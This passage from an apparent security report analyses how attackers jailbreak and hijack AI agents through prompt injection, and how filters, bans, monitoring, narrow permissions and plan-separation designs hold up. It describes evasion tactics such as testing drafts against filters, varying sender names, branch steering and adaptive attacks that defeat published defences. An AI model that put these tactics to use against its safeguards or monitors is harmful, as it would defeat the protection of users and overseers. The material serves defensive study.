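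In a second version, each defence only slows the attacker down, while the defender tries to notice the attack before it gets through. The chance that an attack goes unnoticed is e^(−λτm), where λ is the rate of detection, τ is the time it takes to get past one defence, and m is the number of defences. If attackers and defenders both become ten times faster, this chance stays the same, although attackers can then make more attempts. If only the attackers become faster, the chance rises. With ten defences and λτ equal to 1, about one attack in 22,000 goes unnoticed, but if the attackers double their speed, about one in 150 does.

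The most relevant version for a persistent adversary allows attackers to learn. Once an attacker has broken a defence, it stays broken for that attacker until the defender notices the attack and repairs everything. Getting past all m defences takes an average of m(1 − q)/q failed attempts. If each of these goes unnoticed with probability u, the chance that at least one of A attackers succeeds is approximately:

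L = 1 − (1 − u^(m(1−q)/q))ᴬ

Lohn describes 100,000 attackers facing 15 defences, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break. If the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, the chance that any attacker gets through all 15 is just under 5%. Doubling the number of attackers only raises it to about 9%. In this model, an attacker who starts again after being caught counts as another attacker, so one group that starts 100,000 times is as dangerous as 100,000 groups that each start once.

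Small changes for the worse matter just as much. If the defender notices 2.5% of attempts instead of 5%, a breach is practically certain. A breach is also more than 99% likely if shared weaknesses make the 15 defences only as effective as ten independent ones. Defences around an AI agent may well share weaknesses, since a text that fools the agent's model may also fool another language model that screens its input.

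Lohn derives his results mathematically, without field data. He also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn and that every attempt gives the defender a chance to notice. Neither assumption is safe for agents, because people have shared jailbreaks for years, and the group that wants the executive's files can practise on its own subscription, where failed attempts may look like an ordinary customer's odd emails.

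### What could still hold attackers back

Even if break-ins become cheap, thieves still have to turn them into money. Carlini and colleagues had a model carry out a $500 transfer on a bank's website. The transfer took 11 clicks and seven text entries, and cost $3. The real bank would have blocked the theft because it requires a second confirmation before paying a new recipient. This supports Herley's view that banks limit what thieves can do with stolen access, though much of his evidence is more than a decade old. The limit matters less to blackmailers, and not at all to spies who only want to read the files.

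Victims worth attacking may also remain rare. When Carlini and colleagues had a model search a million images from the web for sensitive financial information, it found only 12 real examples. At about one cent per image, each example cost more than $800. The Enron search found one affair in 150 mailboxes. If a blackmailer pays $20 to search each mailbox and one in 150 contains something useful, each find has to earn at least $3,000. If the search becomes 100 times cheaper, $30 is enough. Whether this rarity protects anyone therefore depends on the price of searching. The counts are rough, since Carlini and colleagues warn that people wrote different kinds of email in Enron's time.

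Defenders may be able to recognise automated attacks as a group. When Czybik and colleagues ran their emails past the university's filter without special treatment, it flagged only one of 3,949. They point out that the emails reused the same sender names, which would have exposed the whole campaign. But they did not test a filter that checks for repeated names, and an attacker could easily vary them. OpenAI says its safeguards are now better at using information from several conversations, and that it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. This plausibly helps, but we can't tell how much from OpenAI's overall refusal rate.

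Automation may make a persistent adversary easier to notice, because a program that tries 5,000 messages on the group's own subscription leaves a much more obvious record than a person who tries 20. The group could practise on a downloaded model instead, but in the Arena, attacks that worked on weak models rarely worked on strong ones.

Defenders can also automate. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). This is good evidence that AI helps defenders find and fix flaws, but not that fewer attacks succeed. Organisations still have to install the updates, and patching ordinary software doesn't stop an agent from obeying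 instructions in an email.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks attackers will benefit more from AI because defenders can't yet use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). This is a judgement about the future, but it is worth taking seriously because an attacker whose program makes a mistake usually loses one attempt, while a company whose automated defence makes a mistake may cut off its own customers.

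## Which defences work against which attackers?

A company that runs an agent can make each attack less likely to succeed, allow attackers fewer attempts, or limit the damage when an attack works. Lowering the success rate helps a lot against a crowd. Limiting the number of attempts and what a successful attack can reach matters more against a group that can keep trying for months.

### Refusal training and filters

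Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and to ignore instructions in emails or web pages. This training lowers an attack's chance of success but does not bring it to zero. A *filter* is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks what the agent reads, writes or is about to do. The classifiers that people attacked in Anthropic's bounties were filters against misuse.

Anthropic also uses filters against hijacking. Auto mode, a feature of Claude Code, looks for hidden instructions in the web pages and files the agent reads, and a classifier blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or out of line with the user's request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the company Trajectory Labs ran 72 hijacking scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in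 auto mode.

This is stronger evidence that the models' training works than that the filter does. Without auto mode, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded, or about two in 2,160 across the three models, so the filter had almost no successful attacks to stop. The attacks were also developed on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had revised them to get past auto mode.

A persistent adversary would revise them. Later the same month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked 80% of the time, according to Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who has written about prompt injection for years. In a few runs the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Rehberger's method exploited the agent's working environment. Unlike in an ordinary injection, the agent never followed malicious instructions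 from the website. A fixed set of 72 scenarios is unlikely to cover every such route.

### Is a filter that stops 99% of attacks worth having?

Willison calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless", because an attacker will look for the ones that get through and needs only one to steal someone's private data. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* treats a vendor's claimed 95% detection rate as a failing grade. Herley's economic analysis suggests that such filters are worth having, at least against thieves who attack many people at once.

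In the earlier example, an attacker spends $500 on planting a page and hijacks 200 of the assistants that read it. If each mailbox is worth $20 to him, he takes in $4,000 without a filter. A filter that stops 99% of these attacks leaves him with two mailboxes worth $40, so he would lose $460 and has no reason to plant the page. The filter then prevents all of the harm, even though it would have let one attack in 100 through. Hobbyists who attack for fun may carry on, but they succeed a hundredth as often.

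Suppose the group that wants one executive's files has a best message that would have a 50% chance of hijacking her assistant without a filter. If the filter stops 99% of such messages at random, each message has a 0.5% chance of succeeding. Five messages give the group a 2.5% chance of at least one success, and 139 give it an even chance. How well the filter protects her therefore depends on how many messages the group can send before somebody notices.

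A text that gets past a real filter once will probably get past it again, so the group can test drafts on its own subscription and send her only one that has passed. If one draft in 100 passes, the group needs 100 drafts on average to find one, and 300 drafts give it a 95% chance. At a hypothetical ten cents per automated attempt, the search costs about $10 on average, and the message the group sends may have nearly the original 50% chance of working.

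Willison is right about attackers who can make many attempts, can see which ones work, and need only one success to get what they want. The economic reply is right about attackers who use the same text on many people and earn little from each, but it also assumes that the crowd doesn't learn. A filter that stops 99 of the 100 texts in circulation will stop far fewer than 99% of attacks once everyone has switched to the hundredth.

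Willison's advice is less absolute than his remark about worthless filters. Fernando Irarrázaval challenged people to make his AI assistant leak a secret by emailing it. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. Discussing the challenge, Willison accepted that training now makes such attacks much harder, but said the failures gave "no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach. He still recommends against deploying an agent if an injection could make it do irreversible damage.

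The arithmetic supports his caution. Even if the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate as high as one in 2,000. Someone who made 5,000 attempts with that success rate would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The participants averaged three attempts each, so the challenge tested the assistant against a crowd rather than a single persistent attacker.

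### Retraining detectors as attacks change

A filter also becomes less effective as attackers change their methods. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

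Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, with the detector set to flag 0.1% of harmless requests by mistake. Each new version learned from the labels that the previous week's version had given to requests. This worked as well as having people label every request, because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for each version to recognise most of the following week's.

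These results apply mainly to a crowd whose members copy one another. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks were drawn at random from only 76 texts on a jailbreak-sharing website, with more weight given to texts that were popular or quickly gaining votes. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not try to evade the detector. When tested on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that were new to it, the detector caught only 10% and 14% of those that produced harmful answers.

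Their second method recognises a jailbreak by its effect instead of its wording. A program replaces the harmful question in a suspicious request with ten other harmful questions, one at a time, and counts how many kinds of harmful answer a test model gives. The method caught 51% and 79% of the unfamiliar attacks. It was less accurate on ordinary jailbreaks and flagged 1% of harmless requests, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts to new threats.

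Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% is a problem for a large service. If one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak, a million requests contain 1,000 jailbreaks and 999,000 harmless requests. The detector would flag 997 of the jailbreaks and 999 of the harmless requests, so about half of its alarms would be false. An alarm may be good enough grounds for withholding one answer, but it is weak grounds for closing an account.

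### Fast patching

Companies can also block particular attacks as they learn of them. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains that Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated tools, paid outside researchers and public posts. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is new and generate variants of it for training. Because retraining takes time, they can first make a "point fix" by changing a setting, for example to block a pattern of text or require the user to confirm a certain action.

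Fast patching works well against a crowd, because the company can read the same public posts that spread the attack. In the earlier example of a public jailbreak, waiting a week to block it made the harm seven times as large. A fix that blocks only particular wording may not last, as with OpenAI's 2023 safeguard. If a group keeps its method secret, the company can't patch the weakness until somebody else finds it.

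Some weaknesses are also hard to patch. Willison describes hidden instructions that copy themselves from one Word document to another when people use Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Microsoft had 144 days to work on the problem before the researcher, Håkon Måløy, published it, but there was still no fix for the whole class of attack.

A fix can also create new gaps. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had beaten auto mode, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. On a second set that Anthropic had never seen, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

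### Rate limits, bans and identity checks

A *rate limit* caps how many requests an account can make in a given time. A limit of 20 attempts a day makes no difference to a hobbyist who tries five times and gives up. It barely slows a patient misuser. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, he needs 139 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, and he can make them in a week. The limit does more against an automated attack, since a program would need 250 days to make 5,000 attempts, or 25 days if the attacker had ten accounts.

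Bans make attackers replace their accounts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the company closes the account after a failed attempt with probability b. The chance that an account succeeds before the company closes it is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success (p) and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account banned (b). An account then makes about 18 attempts on average before it succeeds or is banned, and it has a 9.1% chance of succeeding. For a person with only one account who would otherwise make 1,000 attempts, the risk of a ban lowers the chance of success from 99% to 9.1%. A group with ten independent accounts still has a 61.6% chance of at least one success, because 1 − (1 − 0.0913)¹⁰ = 0.616.

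Bans do little to stop people who make only a few attempts, since most of them quit before the company catches them. If 10,000 people each plan to try ten times, bans reduce the expected number who succeed from 489 to 393. Bans may prevent more harm by discouraging people who need to keep their accounts, and by stopping those who succeed from reusing the same jailbreak every day.

Each ban costs a group with many accounts the price of a replacement. The group uses up an average of 11 accounts per success, or about $330 if a subscription costs $30. That is more than most hobbyists would pay to make an assistant swear, but very little to an industrial spy. The company can raise this cost by detecting more attempts. If it detects half of all failures and closes the accounts responsible, only 1% of accounts succeed and the group needs about 100 per success.

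*Identity checks*, such as asking for a passport or a company registration, make each account harder to replace. If each account also needs a false identity that costs $500, the expected cost of a successful attack rises from $330 to about $5,800. Hobbyists and petty fraudsters may not try if they have to give their names. But a state can supply as many identities as it needs. The checks also require honest customers to trust the company with their documents.

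These measures do little against hijacking, because the attacker needs no account with the victim's agent. The company can block a sender, but a new address costs almost nothing, and the agent that read the message runs on the victim's account. During Irarrázaval's challenge, the flood of incoming email got a Google account suspended, but this didn't stop the senders. A ban can inconvenience hijackers only by taking away the subscription they use for practice.

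Limits on an agent's actions work better than limits on the attacker's accounts. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests an attack that splits a payment into pieces small enough to need no approval. The attack always succeeded without a limit on the total and never succeeded with one.

### Monitoring across accounts and time

A company can also compare activity across accounts and follow each account for weeks. Against a crowd, it looks for the same text in many places. If 5,000 users' assistants read nearly identical emails with hidden instructions, the company needs to confirm only one hijacking before it can block the other copies and check which assistants have already followed the instructions.

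Against a persistent adversary, the company needs to recognise when seemingly separate events have one cause. The group's ten accounts may share a payment card, a device or a habit of phrasing. If the company links them and closes all ten the first time it catches one, the group's chance of success drops from 61.6% back to 9.1%. Monitoring over time can also reveal that an attacker is practising. A test mailbox receives dozens of revisions of the same hidden instructions, whereas an ordinary victim receives instructions from various strangers, so the company may notice the revisions before the executive receives the final version.

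*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that checking each request separately can miss misuse spread over many requests, and that tracking a user's requests over time detects more of it.

Monitoring requires the company to keep and examine records of what its customers' assistants read, which many business customers would dislike. It also can't detect an attacker practising on a downloaded model, so the only evidence it could find may be a single message to the executive.

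### Narrow permissions

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do even if an attacker controls it. Willison warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out, which he calls the *lethal trifecta*. An agent that lacks any one of these can't be tricked by a stranger's email into sending the stranger its user's files. He thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest of the three to restrict without making the agent much less useful.

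OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests that ChatGPT could use to send data to an attacker. Hidden instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, said the mode was for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle, and not for everyone.

An optional protective mode is a sensible way to treat crowds and persistent adversaries differently. The executive can turn it on and give up some features for a protection that doesn't depend on recognising the attack, while most of the other 99,999 users rely on filters. But somebody has to know who is at risk, and the colleague whose messages she trusts may not think to turn it on.

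Narrow permissions can prevent misuse too. In 2026, according to Willison, hackers took over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to link them to new email addresses. They needed no skill or persistence, because Meta had connected the chatbot to its account recovery system. A better filter might have stopped some of the hackers, but Meta would have prevented all of these takeovers by not letting the chatbot change an account's email address.

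Permissions are hard to choose for an agent that does many jobs. An email assistant has to read strangers' messages and send replies, so the company can't remove either ability. It could forbid the assistant to send files to anyone the user has never written to, which would block most theft but also some legitimate files sent to new clients. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *sandboxing* (running an agent in an isolated environment) as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs its own configuration.

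Fixed restrictions can also have holes. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could by default contact only approved internet domains, but the security company PromptArmor found a way to send a user's files out through one of them. Willison still trusts fixed rules more than filters, because a rule that blocks a route on the first attempt will also block it on the thousandth.

### Separating untrusted text from the agent's plan

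An ordinary agent reads an email and then decides what to do next, so the email can influence the decision. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers and colleagues published in 2025, makes the agent plan before it reads anything from outside. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how the parts fit together.

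Suppose a user asks the email assistant to find the address of a venue in Bob's last message and send it to Alice. A *privileged* model sees only this request and writes a short program to fetch the message, extract the address and send it to Alice. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the message and returns the address. An interpreter runs the program and labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the company's rules.

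If Bob's message contains hidden instructions to forward invoices to a stranger, the quarantined model may follow them, but it can only return text where the address should be. The program has no step for forwarding invoices, and the hidden text can't add one. Practice therefore doesn't raise the success rate of this kind of attack, so the design is especially valuable against a persistent adversary.

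CaMeL does nothing against misuse, since it treats the user's request as trusted. It also can't guarantee that the quarantined model's output is true. In the earlier hidden-deadline scenario, CaMeL would stop the assistant from marking the email as read, but the summary could still omit the deadline.

### What CaMeL and its successors cost

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a larger drop in task completion in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, which tested systems where one agent delegates work to others. With CaMeL, the share of ordinary professional tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so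 it may shrink as models get better at planning.

On a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, CaMeL lowered the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which attackers had hijacked in 36.1% and 24.6% of attempts. Without CaMeL, the rate for Claude Fable 5 was 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack. The reason to accept CaMeL's drawbacks even with GPT-5.5 is to protect against new attacks from a persistent adversary, which the benchmark doesn't test because its attacks are fixed.

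The few attacks that still worked against CaMeL exploited the handover between agents. Although each agent was secure by itself, one agent treated a web page as untrusted data but then copied the page's text into an instruction to a second agent, which trusted the instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. No attack succeeded after that, but the average share of ordinary tasks the agents completed fell by a further 3.2 percentage points.

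Planning ahead is harder for an agent that operates a screen, because it doesn't know what will appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model wrote a plan with many branches, such as one for when a cookie notice appears. The plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and companies charge for) as an undefended agent.

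Foerster and colleagues report that their design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. With five attempts at each task, it completed 62 of the 109 tasks (57%) that an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had solved. With one attempt it completed 31 (28%), which is the more relevant figure for a user who wants a task done once.

The design is also vulnerable to an attack that Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. An attacker can't add a step to the plan, but can use misleading screen content to make the agent take a branch the plan already contains. In their tests, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement led the agent to a malicious website, and extra checks by other models did not reliably prevent this. Steering is easiest for routine steps that appear in almost every plan. To steer a specific task such as a payment, the attacker has to predict much more of the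 plan, which a persistent adversary who knows the target's habits is more likely to do than a crowd.

Other designs from 2026 make different trade-offs:

- *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that plans first and can also label data and block forbidden flows. With the labels on, none of 949 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 29% of tasks instead of 53%. Without them only four attacks succeeded, all in banking tasks.
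- *APPA* (2026) describes a system that looks for a safe way to continue after it blocks an action, instead of giving up. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, and agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks.
- *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command-line tool that tracks where data goes. It blocked every attack without asking the user anything, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output.
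- Nikolaou and colleagues check CaMeL's whole plan against a company's rules before the agent uses any tool. If the plan breaks a rule, the system explains the problem to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. The check is cautious and may reject some safe plans.

The zeros come from different tests, so they don't show which design is safest. But they suggest that blocking known injections is no longer the hard part, and that these designs now differ mainly in how much useful work the agent can still do.

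### Asking a person first

Many agents ask the user before they act, but users rarely refuse. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. At one point in each session, the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 13.6% refused it, while Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

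Human review would have added little to auto mode's filter. The testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The two checks tended to miss the same commands, so together they were weaker than two independent checks would be, as in Lohn's model of shared weaknesses.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic has an interest in promoting auto mode. But other research also finds that people are poor at this job. *Are You Sure?* (2026) found that many of its 303 participants were easy to deceive through an agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reported problems partly to user review. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not explain what the command would do to their files. *Let the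 Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness and deadlines more than trust, so an agent that learns from them may wrongly infer trust.

People review approval prompts better when the prompts are rarer and easier to understand. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions, although they may reject many plans for reasons other than safety. The prompt also has to describe the action's consequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action that is harmless by itself can complete something the user has forbidden. For example, copying a plan into a folder seems safe unless the prompt mentions that a competitor can open it.

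A persistent adversary can also keep asking. If the executive rejects 90% of malicious requests, ten requests give the group a 65% chance that she approves at least one. If the assistant locks the action after her first refusal, the group's chance falls to 10%, because only its first request can succeed. *Approve What, Exactly?* notes that each remaining request still depends on the judgement of a person who can make mistakes. A crowd's request to pay an unknown company may look odd enough to refuse, but a group that has studied the executive will name a supplier she already pays.

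When the user is the attacker, asking the user to approve the agent's actions can't prevent misuse, because the user will approve them. Someone else has to decide whether to allow the action, such as a second employee who confirms large payments.

### The defences compared

| Defence | Against a crowd | Against a persistent adversary | Route it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and filters | Strong; can make mass attacks unprofitable | Weak if the group can test drafts | Both | False alarms |
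| Fast patching | Strong once an attack is public | None while the method is secret | Both | Constant work; rewording may defeat a fix |
| Rate limits | Little, as each person tries only a few times | Slow automated attacks, but more accounts get around them | Mostly misuse; limits on actions also help against hijacking | Inconvenience for heavy users |
| Bans and identity checks | Moderate, mostly through deterrence | Raise the price; stronger if the company links accounts | Misuse | Wrongful bans; loss of privacy |
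| Monitoring across accounts and time | Strong against copied text | Can expose practice, but may miss a single careful attempt | Both | Loss of privacy |
| Narrow permissions | Strong | Strong for anything the agent can't do | Both | Lost features; configuration |
| Separating untrusted text from the plan | Strong | Strong against added actions, weaker against false data | Hijacking | Fewer tasks completed |
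| Human approval | Moderate if requests are rare and clear | Weak if the request looks plausible | Hijacking; misuse only if someone else approves | Interruptions and fatigue |

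## How should an agent be tested for each kind of attacker?

A company that adds a filter or narrows an agent's permissions needs to know how much safer the agent has become, and its estimate depends on what its testers measure. A filter that stops 99% of attacks can defeat a mass mailer but barely slow down a group that tests draft attacks, so no single number can describe the filter's value against both.

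### What the common numbers measure

The attack success rate is an average over all attempts. To estimate the damage from a crowd, multiply it by the number of attempts the company expects and by the average loss per success:

expected loss = attempts × success rate × average loss

This works even if members of the crowd copy one another, since copying doesn't change the average number of successes. But the test has to use the attacks people actually send, in the same proportions. If nine in ten fraudsters paste a text that the agent always ignores, a test that gives every text equal weight will overstate the damage.

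A persistent adversary needs only one success and can keep trying, so success within k tries is a better measure of that threat. The value of k should be at least the number of tries the attacker can make before giving up or getting caught, because testers can't learn much from ten tries about a group that can make 1,000.

For misuse, some testers also report how many hours experts need to find the first universal jailbreak. Multiplying those hours by an hourly wage gives a rough cost, so a jailbreak that takes 40 hours at $100 an hour costs about $4,000. An estimate from a single result is very uncertain, though. If experts find jailbreaks at a constant rate, one find after 40 hours gives a 95% confidence interval of 11 to about 1,600 hours for the true average. If five separate teams took 40 hours on average, the interval would narrow to 20 to 123 hours.

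| Measure | Attacker it suits | Route | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Crowd | Both | Whether a few weak tasks account for most successes |
| Success within k tries | Persistent adversary | Both | What each try costs, and what happens after k tries |
| Hours to the first universal jailbreak | Persistent adversary | Misuse | Partial jailbreaks, luck, and money spent on automation |

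### Two versions of the email assistant

Suppose the company that sells the email assistant has to choose between two new versions (all figures here are invented). In version A, every attempt to hijack the assistant has a 0.1% chance of success, whatever the attacker wants it to do. In version B, each attempt has a 10% chance of success for 5% of the tasks an attacker might want done and no chance for the other 95%, so the average success rate is 0.5%.

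A crowd makes 20,000 attempts a month, spread evenly over the tasks, and each success costs $200. One group makes 1,000 independent attempts to get the executive's files, and losing them would cost her employer $500,000.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Crowd's expected successes per month | 20 | 100 |
| Expected loss to the crowd per month | $4,000 | $20,000 |
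| Success within 10 tries | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| Success within 1,000 tries | 63% | 5% |
| Expected loss from the group's campaign | $316,000 | $25,000 |

Version A is five times better against the crowd, but the executive is much safer with version B. Version A would also look better in a test that stopped at ten tries, because version B becomes safer only after about 50. If the testers record which tasks failed, the company may be able to repair version B's weak tasks and protect everyone.

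### Why fixed tests mislead

Many tests replay a fixed set of known attacks. These tests take little effort to run and let a developer compare two versions of an agent on the same texts, but they represent only attackers who copy what others have written. An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker revises based on how the defence responds.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

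Two of the defences add wording to the agent's prompt. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the search 96%. The search also beat three of four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71%.

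Part of the difference arises because a program that keeps revising its attack gets many more tries than a text that testers send once. The program could also see each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker usually can't. Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much computing power that would take. Their results are therefore a serious warning about persistent adversaries but provide little evidence about crowds. The researchers accept that filters are still useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

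They also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded every time. This compares one program with the combined efforts of many people, so it doesn't show that a typical person outperforms it. But a company that tests only with such a program will miss weaknesses that people can find.

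Newer models show the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attempts to jailbreak Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed templates, such as codes and role-play, succeeded in at most 0.2% of about 50,000 attempts on each model. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from a program that rewrote its prompt after each refusal, usually within one or two rewrites. A developer who tested only the templates would have thought both models were nearly immune.

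### What attackers learn between tries

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much an attacker gains from earlier failures. They wrote 21 scenarios, most of them about planted instructions or leaks of private data, and had AI models attack one another. The attacking model could try up to 15 times in each contest and was shown its earlier attempts and the replies to them. The defending model started fresh each time, as an email assistant might when a new message arrives.

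Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked and defended, in 945 contests altogether.

| Defending model | Broken on the first try | Broken within 15 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising at the fifteenth try, so 15 is a limit of the test and not of the attackers.

The table alone is weak evidence that the attackers learned. If every try against Opus had the same 0.55% chance of success, 7.9% of contests would still end in a success within 15 tries, and there would be an 18% chance of seeing no first-try successes in 315 contests. A separate experiment on three scenarios gives stronger evidence. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers that couldn't won none of 36, although both had 15 tries. The success rate within 15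 tries can therefore depend heavily on whether the attacker revises a text or starts again each time.

Attackers succeeded in 57.4% of contests, but in only 31.5% when the defending model could also see the earlier attempts. Testers should therefore give an agent the same memory it has in use. A hijacker who sends separate emails may face a fresh session every time. A misuser can also start over by opening a new chat, unless the company tracks activity across conversations.

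Jain and colleagues then replayed successful attack sequences unchanged. They worked 67% of the time against the model they had originally beaten, but only 12% against the other two. A fixed test built from attacks on another company's model can therefore make an agent look much safer than it is.

Averages also hid opposite weaknesses among the models. In one scenario, the agent had to protect a password it had received during the session. Attackers got it from Opus in 30 of 60 contests, from GPT-5.4 in six and from Gemini in three. In another scenario, the attacker forged a message from someone in authority, which fooled Gemini in 26 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus in none. A persistent adversary who knows which model an agent uses can start with the kind of attack that model resists least.

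A defence can have equally uneven effects. Across six scenarios, adding a paragraph that told the model to trust the original task over later contradictions reduced attackers' success rate from 41% to 26%. It eliminated successful forgeries in two scenarios. In the password scenario, attackers won 18 of 45 contests either way, so the defence would not help a customer whose main worry is a leaked password.

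The agents in these contests produced text and did not operate real tools. Most combinations of scenario and models had only five contests. An attacking model may also refuse to write an attack that a person would try. The differences between models are less certain than the general finding that attackers do better when they can learn.

In a separate competition, participants wrote their own software around the same small model. Success rates differed by 26.5 percentage points between defenders. Testing the model alone is therefore a poor substitute for testing the finished agent.

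### Variety matters more than the number of attacks

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which training on a larger collection of automated attacks led to a weaker defence. The experiment used two small models and two kinds of training. In *supervised* training, the model learns to copy the actions it would have taken without the attack. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts the task and is rewarded if it finishes the user's job without obeying the attacker. The table gives the success rate of the most effective of three unfamiliar attack methods on 40 tasks.

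| Model and training | Smaller collection | Larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% |

The larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four set-ups, but only the first difference is large; the others are one or two tasks out of 40. For Llama, the two collections were also nearly the same size, at 1,671 and 1,783 attacks. The experiment is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but weaker evidence that it usually makes the defence worse.

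To test whether a lack of variety was responsible, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. They reduced these descriptions to a list of basic strategies and scored how well the list explained a set of unfamiliar attacks, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If a tool kept finding useful new strategies, its score should have risen as its collection grew. One tool's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and the other's stopped improving or fell after the early stages.

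Their own tool, PIPETTE, earns an extra reward for an attack that works and that its existing list of strategies explains poorly:

extra reward = success × (1 − explanation score)

Success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, so the tool gets no credit for strange text that has no effect. PIPETTE's collections scored about 0.60 and 0.77. Adaptive attacks succeeded against agents trained with the complete method in 0% to 10% of tasks on AgentDojo. The method also changes how the agent learns from the attacks, so this result can't be attributed to variety alone.

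A security test should also measure how many normal tasks the agent completes. An agent that does nothing can't be hijacked, so a low attack success rate is impressive only if the agent can still do its job. In the experiments, Llama-8B completed 40% of its normal tasks before training but only 15% after supervised training on the smaller collection.

### From expert hours to expected harm

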